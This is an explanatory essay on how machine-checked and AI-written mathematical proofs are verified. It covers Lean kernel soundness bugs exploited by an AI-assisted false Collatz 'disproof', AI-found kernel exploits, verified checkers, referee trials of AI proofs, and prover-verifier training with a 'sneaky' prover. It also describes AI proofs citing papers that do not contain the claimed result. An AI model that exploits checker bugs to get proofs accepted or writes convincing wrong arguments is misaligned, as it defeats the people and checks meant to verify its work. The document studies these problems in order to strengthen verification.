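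None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because the kernel accepted a proof of the formal statement and an error in the written text can't change that. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Both mismatches they found concern intermediate steps. The Lean proof doesn't use the four-derivative estimate, so the theorem doesn't depend on it. The risk is that a mathematician will take that estimate from the written proof and use it elsewhere, believing that a machine has checked it.

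In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also judge the theorem separately from the text. They see little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They add that many of the written and formal versions in the October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

Bastounis and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, then n is undefined, and no program can recognise all such cases. Translating the definition into Lean can hide the problem. For example, the equation a + b = n always has the solution a = n, b = 0, so no smallest exception exists.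 But one of Mathlib's operations for finding a smallest element returns 0 for an empty set, so facts can then be proved in Lean about a number that the textbook never defined.

That result applies to a single program that must handle every possible text, so it does not show that any particular translation is wrong. A translator who encounters this definition can try to prove that the number exists. Another Mathlib operation, `Nat.find`, requires such a proof before it returns anything.

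Their warning matters more when an AI system translates the statements as well as the proofs. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, went through them and concluded that the system had accurately formalised 0%. Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had also checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI models.

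### Narrowing the gap

The surest remedy is to build statements from definitions that people have already reviewed, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Avigad and colleagues want a comprehensive, high-quality library for this purpose, and warn that AI-generated code does not automatically contribute to one. When the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on sphere packing, the mathematicians already working on the project found it easier to discard the code than to clean it up. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every later theorem that uses it, but more people use each definition and have a chance to notice the error.

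When a definition is new, its author can check it by proving test lemmas, simple facts that should hold if the definition is right. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so if Lean can prove that the group in the library has a different number, the definition is wrong. Passing this test doesn't prove the definition right, because different groups can have the same size. There are even two different simple groups with 20,160 elements. Each further lemma, such as one about the group's subgroups, rules out more wrong definitions.

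Authors can also make the statements easy to find. For a set of results released in August 2026, OpenAI supplied a file listing the name, location and axioms of twelve main theorems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who wants to check the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. This saves the most work when the statements use only Mathlib's definitions. A one-line statement of the Hodge conjecture would still depend on the 10,000 lines behind it.

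People still have to read the formal statements and confirm that they match the original problems. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the new release. A month later Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four of his questions for many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

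## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: who checks the proof checker

A Lean certificate can be trusted only if the kernel rejects every invalid proof. In July 2026 the kernel accepted one, and so did nanoda, the main program people use to double-check the kernel.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying a simple rule. If the number is even, you halve it, and if it is odd, you multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has turned up no exceptions, as Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026).

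In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reconstructs what happened. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture that an AI model had helped to produce. The disproof contained no "sorry", and both checkers accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault as issue 14576. `False` is Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from it, so the fault was not specific to Collatz, and anyone could have used it to "prove" the conjecture just as easily. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report and released a corrected version the same day.

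A false proof of an uninteresting lemma that everybody expected to be true might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because it would have attracted less scrutiny than a disproof of a famous conjecture.

### How the disproof passed two checkers

Lean lets users define a new type of data by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, could be a label together with a list of smaller trees. Lean users call such a type nested because it appears inside another type, in this case the list. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating an auxiliary one without the nesting. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data used, this step dropped the parameter before the kernel had checked it, so a meaningless expression there could go unchecked.

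Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in the programming language Rust. It did check that spot, but it had a different gap. An expression that picks out one component of a structured object, as h.1 picks out the first half of a pair, also includes the name of the object's type. Nanoda did not verify that name, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the kernel never examined.

Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's gap, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. The disproof passed only on a version of nanoda that predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested another explanation: AI models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available.

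A third checker, lean4lean, had the same gap as the official kernel because its author had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the gap could also mislead people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Using two checkers with unrelated flaws protects much better against accidental errors than against a deliberate search for an invalid proof that passes both. Suppose each checker accepts one invalid proof in a million. An accidentally invalid proof would then pass both about once in a trillion attempts. This calculation does not apply to a proof built to pass, because a single proof can exploit a different flaw in each checker, and a search that can test its drafts on both needs only one success.

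Ordinary Lean code could not reach the gap in the kernel, because the part of Lean that translates what a user types would have rejected the meaningless expression. Reaching it required a program that handed definitions directly to the kernel, so some people proposed restricting such programs. De Moura calls this idea misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

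### More bugs, most of them found by AI

Lean had another soundness bug that summer besides issue 14576. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July, three days before Kumar's post. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

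After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for faults, which led to six repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six faults as soundness problems, one as a possible soundness problem and two as neither. Only one could have misled someone using comparator without an external checker. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the faults Selsam found.

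In September the developers closed three more routes to a proof of `False`, which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and chained them together, so whether it counted two expressions as equal could depend on the order in which it had compared others. An OpenAI agent wrote two exploits, and nanoda caught both.
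- The kernel's test for whether something is a proposition could answer "no" when it should have rejected the expression. Here nanoda accepted the false proof too. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug.
- The third fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean's programs run. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make a counter overflow and corrupt the official kernel's data. Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

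All three required deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone who receives a proof from an untrusted source, but matter little to a mathematician checking their own work.

These bugs raise a general problem. A checker is software, so trusting it seems to require another check. If that check is also software, it needs its own check, and so on without end. People have tried to stop this regress by reading the checker's code, running several checkers, and proving a checker correct.

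### A kernel small enough to read

The de Bruijn criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s. A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces complete proofs in a simple language that a small program can check. Then only the small program has to be correct, however complicated the software that found the proofs.

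Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines a sceptical reader who is given computer files said to contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is far too long to read, but the reader can read a simple checker, understand why it accepts only valid steps, and run it on the files. Pollack thinks that belief has to come from a person's own experience of understanding something, so he has the reader understand the checker instead of the proof.

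Reading the checker's code instead of the proofs saves a sceptic work only if the code is shorter, which has not always been true. Pollack repeats a remark by the computer scientist J Moore that, for years, the code of an early proof assistant called NQTHM was longer than all the proofs anyone had checked with it.

Some kernels are very small. The proof assistant HOL Light's has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues that Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory or simple type theory, developers can derive recursive data types and functions from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot cause a contradiction. Borrowing Bertrand Russell's terms, Paulson calls putting nested types into the kernel "theft" and deriving them "honest toil", which he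 admits is "like breaking rocks".

Lean's history supports him. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. For Lean 4, the developers added large-number arithmetic, nested types and built-in projections (the operation that picks out a component), mainly for speed, and soundness bugs appeared. Both gaps behind the Collatz disproof involve these features. But a small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness. Paulson says that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, although few, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

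Someone who reads the kernel still has to trust their own reading, the compiler that turns the kernel's code into a running program, the operating system and the processor. Pollack adds the code that prints the theorem on the screen, which people often overlook. The checker works on an internal form of the statement, while the reader sees text. If the two don't match, the checker can correctly check a different theorem from the one displayed.

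### Several independent checkers

Pollack also recommends rechecking a proof with other programs. Lean stores the complete proof, so anyone can write a program to check it. Breitner counts 36 such checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares them. In a 2026 talk, de Moura argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

Paulson doubts that storing complete proofs is worth the memory it takes. Two days after Gopinathan's report, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In the Collatz case, the independent checker nanoda had failed too. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He even blames proof storage for the kernel failures, since the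 logics that store complete proofs are the ones that seem to need large kernels.

De Moura responded to the point about Collatz on 1 August. He argued that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false disproof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and one of those bugs was already fixed. A reader with an up-to-date nanoda would have gotten different results from the two checkers. The other bugs found that summer also weaken Paulson's objection. By de Moura's account, nanoda caught every mistake in Selsam's first batch, and in September it caught two more exploits.

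Paulson could reply that those were exercises in which researchers were looking for bugs, and that nanoda has still not caught a false theorem that someone believed. An independent checker can catch one only if an honest proof happens to trigger a kernel bug, and the bugs described above required unusual input that mathematicians almost never write. We should therefore expect no such catches whether or not independent checkers work well. These checkers matter more now that AI models write proofs too long to read and are good at finding bugs.

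The protection depends on how different the checkers are. lean4lean had the same Collatz bug as the official kernel because it shared the kernel's design, and nanoda accepted one of the September proofs. The protection also depends on people running current versions. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow nanoda's changes daily.

De Moura stresses that issue 14576 was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, but running more programs cannot show that the logic is sound.

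### A checker with a proof of its own

A proof that a checker accepts only valid proofs would deal with both programming mistakes and faulty logic. Paulson mentions one for HOL Light, called Candle. For Lean, Mario Carneiro has spent years on lean4lean, which combines a working checker with a formal account of Lean's logic and a proof that the checker follows that logic. This work had exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel before 2026. In August 2026 the proof did not yet cover definitions of new data types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks that completing this part would have revealed the bug.

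Rather than wait, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to build a checker that would justify each of its steps with a proof in set theory. This applied the idea of a certifying algorithm to a proof checker. Each proof the checker accepted would come with evidence, though this would not show that the checker was right in general. Breitner recounts that after a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

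A useful by-product of the work is lean-inductive-models, a tool that rebuilds any Lean definition of a data type from five basic types and proves that the rebuilt version obeys the right rules. This is close to the toil that Paulson wanted. The tool also caught the two September exploits that nanoda caught.

The practical result was con-leche, a proof checker written in Lean and proved correct once for every proof it accepts. The theorem is that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof under Breitner's heavy supervision.

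A model here translates each type into a set, and each expression of that type into a member of the set. When the checker treats two expressions as equal, they must translate to the same thing. `False` should have no proofs, so it translates to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would translate to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche cannot accept one, provided that the set theory is consistent.

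Con-leche can be more reliable than Claude, even though Claude wrote the proof, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof and the result of that check does not depend on who wrote it. Somebody still has to read the theorem to confirm that it means what people think it means. For example, a theorem about a simplified version of con-leche could be true but useless.

Checking con-leche's proof also relies on the official kernel, which had just turned out to have bugs. This apparent circularity would matter only if the proof happened to contain the kind of odd input that triggers one of those bugs, and anyone who suspects this can run other checkers on it. If the official kernel checked this one proof correctly, con-leche's method is right for every later proof as well. A user who relies on the official kernel alone has to hope that it checks each new proof correctly.

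The theorem describes con-leche's code as defined in Lean's logic, but the computer runs the output of Lean's compiler, supported by Lean's runtime. A fault in either could make the running program behave differently from the code in the theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows con-leche's method. Rust has its own compiler and runtime, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that they contain the same bug as Lean's. A memory fault like the one in September could affect con-leche but not con-ron. But anyone relying on con-ron has to trust that Aeneas describes the behaviour of Rust programs accurately.

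Con-leche is fast even though it is formally verified. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all on a user's project. A month later, volunteers used the same four checkers on the Riemann hypothesis proof.

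### What a checker cannot settle about itself

The condition that set theory is consistent cannot simply be removed. Kurt Gödel's 1931 second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem applies to systems whose rules a program could check, including Lean. Carneiro meets this limit in his verification of lean4lean, where he notes that nothing implying Lean's unconditional soundness can be proved directly in Lean.

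A proof of Lean's consistency inside Lean would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can only prove Lean consistent relative to some other theory. In earlier work, Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if a slightly strengthened form of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. The added axioms assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that gives translations in both directions between set theory and a type theory like Lean's, again with extra axioms about large sets.

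Such results show that the foundations of a Lean proof are nearly as secure as those of a proof on paper, though they do not make mathematics certain. If ZFC turned out to be inconsistent, that would undermine proofs on paper too.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a different limit in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. They then alter it again so that it inserts both alterations whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. They can then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. The compiled compiler will still put them into every new copy, but nobody who reads the source code of either program will find anything wrong.

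A compiler could corrupt a proof checker the same way, making it accept one particular false theorem. Reading con-leche's source code or proving theorems about it would not reveal this. Relying on the running program's own report would not help either, since a corrupted checker could report that it was sound.

Thompson was describing sabotage, but an accidental compiler fault can have a similar effect, as Ilunga (2026) shows in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Ilunga's company, Trail of Bits, found that for certain extreme inputs, one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave an empty result in Lean's logic, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Someone could use both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

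The "proof" relied on an option that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. Using it is faster, but it adds the whole compiler to the trusted base. Every proof that uses the option depends on an extra axiom, which anyone who lists the axioms, as Buzzard advises, would notice.

The practical answer to Thompson is to run the check on systems with as little in common as possible. Pollack suggests compiling a checker with different compilers and running it on different operating systems and processors. He thinks it unlikely that a fault in one platform would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same mistake. A saboteur would have to corrupt all of them in compatible ways.

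### How much risk remains

Each new check raises a doubt of its own, but a smaller one than the doubt it replaces. A reader who could not judge 17 million lines of proof can ask whether a checker works, then whether one theorem about that checker is properly stated, and then whether set theory is consistent and whether two separate compilers have failed in the same way. None of these doubts disappears, but most mathematicians already accept the doubt about set theory, and anyone can reduce the doubt about compilers by using another machine.

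Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that machine-checked proofs cannot gain credibility gradually as ordinary theorems do, so people must accept them on faith or not at all. Pollack disagreed, arguing that a community can examine checkers, compare them and build up experience with them. Lean's developers and users did this in 2026, when they found bugs, fixed them within hours or days, and added checkers that rule out whole classes of mistakes.

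A false proof is unlikely to pass several current checkers, including con-leche and con-ron. That would require a contradiction in set theory, an error in the statement of con-leche's theorem, or faults in the underlying software and hardware that caused all the checkers to accept it. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely these are, but they are much less likely than ordinary failures, such as an outdated checker, reliance on a single kernel, or a formal statement that doesn't mean what was intended.

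The risk also depends on whether anyone is trying to deceive the checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unasked, only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. But models are getting better at finding bugs, and an agent whose only goal is to get a proof accepted has a reason to exploit one. Relying on agents not to try would also mean trusting the AI system, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

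The size of projects may become a more practical difficulty. De Moura says that the current way of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. If exporting and rechecking such a library takes too long, its users will have to rely on the official kernel alone. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

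## First Proof and reader experiments: finding errors in long derivations

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, including the three it withdrew, came only as prose. To check such a manuscript, a reader has to go through its derivation, a chain of steps from known facts to the claim, and notice any step that doesn't follow. A project called First Proof gave AI-written proofs of this kind to expert readers three times in 2026.

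### Proofs that looked right at first

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten problems from their own research in *First Proof*. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that nobody had posted online. The eleven mathematicians kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems with AI. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that in the team's tests, public models produced confident proofs for every problem, but only two were correct.

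Mohammed Abouzaid's own problem was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. One model's proof smoothed the surface near each corner and then along each edge. To keep these steps separate, it required regions around the corners that did not overlap the regions around the edges. No such regions exist, because each edge ends at a corner and any region around the whole edge contains that corner. The objection is simple, yet finding the faulty step took a careful reading. Abouzaid already knew that the proof had a gap somewhere because it never discussed whether the choices at neighbouring corners and edges fitted together, an omission that would not have made a less experienced reader suspicious.

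On 14 February OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems by an internal model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five, because the company had come to believe that its proof for problem 2 was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for a whole family of cases, and some public models had failed on it by choosing a different function for each case.

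Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Google's system Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of them. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that models cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said that nobody who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. A referee can skim the easy parts of a human proof because an author who uses advanced vocabulary correctly has usually mastered the basics. That assumption doesn't hold for language models, so the referee has to read the easy parts of their proofs too. The first round had no formal grading, and according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

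### Thirty referees, two days, 39 proofs

The organisers therefore ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have its work checked and revised. First Proof paid thirty mathematicians to meet at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and judge the results. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

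A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Some referees were unsure whether an error counted as minor. The organisers told them to treat it as minor if they would trust an expert in the field to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
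| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil submitted only nine proofs because technical errors prevented a tenth. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives ProofCouncil's score as six, while Scientific American gives six or seven because some answers were borderline.

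A proof passed if it was correct and comprehensible, even if poor writing or citations made it unfit to publish. Three proofs for problem 2 passed although they closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz without properly crediting him. One copied his terminology and even his labels, and the organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected it immediately if a person had submitted it.

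Referees often gave the same proof different grades. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set built from their reports. The set excludes one system's proofs and every proof on which the referees disagreed, which leaves 16 of about 30. Many of these disagreements were probably between neighbouring grades. For example, one referee rated ProofCouncil's proof for problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand.

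The referees argued longest over ProofCouncil's proof for problem 8. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a "fact" the proof relied on, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions, either of which would have counted as a failure, and the organisers rejected it. The organisers' summaries don't mention any case where one referee would have passed a proof and another would have failed it. This is reassuring, but the referees could ask each other for clarification, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

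### Where the errors were

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest ones. At the crucial point, a proof might appeal to "standard arguments" or cite a paper that did not contain the result. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 4 quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such statement.

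Its proof for problem 5 had a subtler error. The proof cited a result that holds "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero, but used it as if it held everywhere. For example, a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 1/2, so a result that holds almost everywhere on that interval can still fail at 1/2. Ruling out exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem, so the misquoted result hid the step that needed proof. The organisers noted that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

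A reader who gives every line the same attention will find most of such a proof correct. The referees did better because they knew which steps were hard. They also knew the right answer to each problem, since a mathematician had already solved it. Two of Momus's proofs reached an answer known to be false, so a referee could reject them without finding the faulty line. Someone using AI on an unsolved problem has no known answer to compare against.

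The second round does not give a false acceptance rate for the referees, because that would require a more reliable check to compare their decisions with. A Lean proof of each accepted result would come close to being such a check, although it could differ from the written argument, as in the Navier–Stokes case.

In this round, thirty experts spent two days checking proofs. That is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half for each proof of at most 12 pages. *ProofCouncil* (2026) puts the cost of producing a proof at about $350 with the harness and $12 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone.

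### Counting the cost of a wrong proof

In October, First Proof (2026) held a third round with five systems and thirty reviewers. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total.

The organisers also introduced negative marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing instead of a wrong proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a proof needed an average correctness score of at least 0.5 to pass and that a blank scored zero. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the scale ran from −1 to 1, and Anthropic's system Siege declined to answer five of the problems. Siege passed on three problems and an academic harness called MerLean on four, but MerLean's users would have had to read six failed proofs,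 compared with two from Siege. When checking a proof takes an expert more than a day, a system that declines problems it would probably get wrong can be more useful than one that solves slightly more.

### How often ordinary readers notice an error

First Proof's referees were specialists with two days to spend. Most people who read an AI's reasoning have neither that expertise nor that much time. Two experiments planted errors in short derivations to measure how well such readers find them.

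*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 125 undergraduates. Each student read ten solutions to grade-school word problems, four to seven steps long, and had to say whether each was right and, if not, where it went wrong. Nine of the ten contained an error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. One of four groups read plain text. The other three saw the same steps as highlighted text with playback buttons, as pseudocode, or as a graph whose arrows showed how each quantity depended on the others.

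Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. They found the faulty step 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the graph. They took about a minute per solution in every format, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The first pair of figures, which Zhou and colleagues call an error detection rate, is the share of all solutions, good and bad, that students judged correctly. Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 were wrong, so a student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups achieved. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, since a random guess among four to seven steps would succeed at most a quarter of the time. Even these may be too optimistic for everyday use, because people who use a good model on easy problems learn not to expect errors, while students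 who keep finding them learn to look for them.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoided that effect by showing each of 800 online participants only one case. Each case consisted of an image, a short description of a moral situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The reasoning was either free of errors or had one planted fault: a missing premise, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

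Readers flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the inventions, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains, so they accepted 84.5% of the clean chains and 60.6% of the chains with omissions. By the odds formula introduced at the start, a reader's approval multiplies the odds that nothing is missing by only 1.4. If half of all chains had an omission, 58% of the accepted ones would be complete, only slightly more than the 50% before anyone read them.

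Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or inventions because the reader has to work out what should have been on the page. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants may have thought the missing premise too obvious to mention. Readers of mathematics face the same difficulty, because every written proof leaves out steps that its author considers routine. They have to decide whether a missing step is routine or central to the problem, and First Proof's referees often found that it was central.

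Park and colleagues found that confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. They varied only the words that express certainty, such as "might" and "definitely". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their stated trust in the model barely changed. Participants who missed a planted error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 out of 7 on average, close to the 4.21 average among those who read reasoning without errors. Those who noticed a planted error gave an average of 3.30.

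Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read proofs. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were working out why one line followed from the other. Even so, they sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight mathematicians and found that they sometimes tested a step on an example instead of checking the logic formally. Testing an example can expose a false step but cannot show that a step always holds.

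### Why length defeats readers

Suppose each step of a derivation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the whole derivation is free of errors is then about 99% for ten steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps (0.999^1000).

Now let e be the chance that a step is wrong, d the share of errors that the reader catches, and n the number of steps. The chance that the reader misses at least one error is

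1 − (1 − e(1 − d))^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, a reader who catches 90% of errors still misses at least one about 10% of the time, and a reader who catches 60% does so about 33% of the time. If neither reader raises false alarms, these are also the chances that a derivation contains an error when the reader finds none. At 10,000 steps, even the reader who catches 90% misses at least one error 63% of the time.

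A second, independent reader who also catches 60% of errors lowers the 33% to about 15%. The gain is smaller if both readers skim the same dull calculation or trust the same citation.

The formula also assumes that readers stay equally alert throughout the derivation. The students who read plain text in Zhou and colleagues' experiment spent about 65 seconds on four to seven steps, or about 12 seconds a step. At that pace, 1,000 steps of grade-school arithmetic would take more than three hours of unbroken concentration. Research mathematics takes much longer to read, and readers catch fewer errors when they are tired.

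The formula is too pessimistic about real proofs in two respects. First, errors cluster in the difficult steps, so an expert who knows where those are can catch more errors than one who reads every step with equal care. Second, a wrong step does not always mean the theorem is false. Many errors can be repaired, which is why First Proof had a category for minor revisions.

Errors can survive expert attention for a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a more recent example from FrontierMath, a set of 350 advanced problems for testing AI models. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the set and found errors in 42% of the problems, even though experts had prepared them specifically to be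 correct. It revised 135 and removed 12. These problems require a short final answer instead of a proof, so the figure is not an error rate for published mathematics.

### A 940-page draft and its AI readers

In the FrontierMath review, an AI-assisted pass flagged problems before people corrected them. AI models also helped readers check a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University had planned to wait another year before posting it, but he posted it on the day of Alpöge's release. Reading it once at twenty pages a day would take a person 47 days. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

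We can't tell from this how many errors the models missed or how many of their objections were mistaken. But an objection is much easier to check than a proof. If a model claims that a lemma on page 600 is false and gives a counterexample, a mathematician can test the counterexample, much as anyone can multiply Cole's factors. A model that reports no errors offers nothing comparable to check. AI readers can therefore be useful for rejecting long proofs even when nobody trusts them enough to accept a proof on their word.

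### Training models to write for a checker

Developers can try to make the text easier to check instead of improving the reader. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that training a model only to reach correct answers to grade-school problems could make its written solutions harder to follow. They then trained the model through a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions then become training examples for the next verifier.

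As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method can therefore make correct reasoning easier to check, but a model rewarded for convincing people, whether or not it is right, learns to write errors that they miss.

The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. It probably arises because one model has to learn both how to solve the problem and how to write for a weaker reader.

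*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model, the solver, only to be correct, and another, the translator, to turn the solver's solution into a form that a weaker verifier can check. The paper proves that at equilibrium, when neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, the translator's output is faithful to the solver's solution and checkable. In its experiments, the legibility tax disappeared. However, the translator is trained to produce output that a weaker AI model can check, and people may find different things hard to check.

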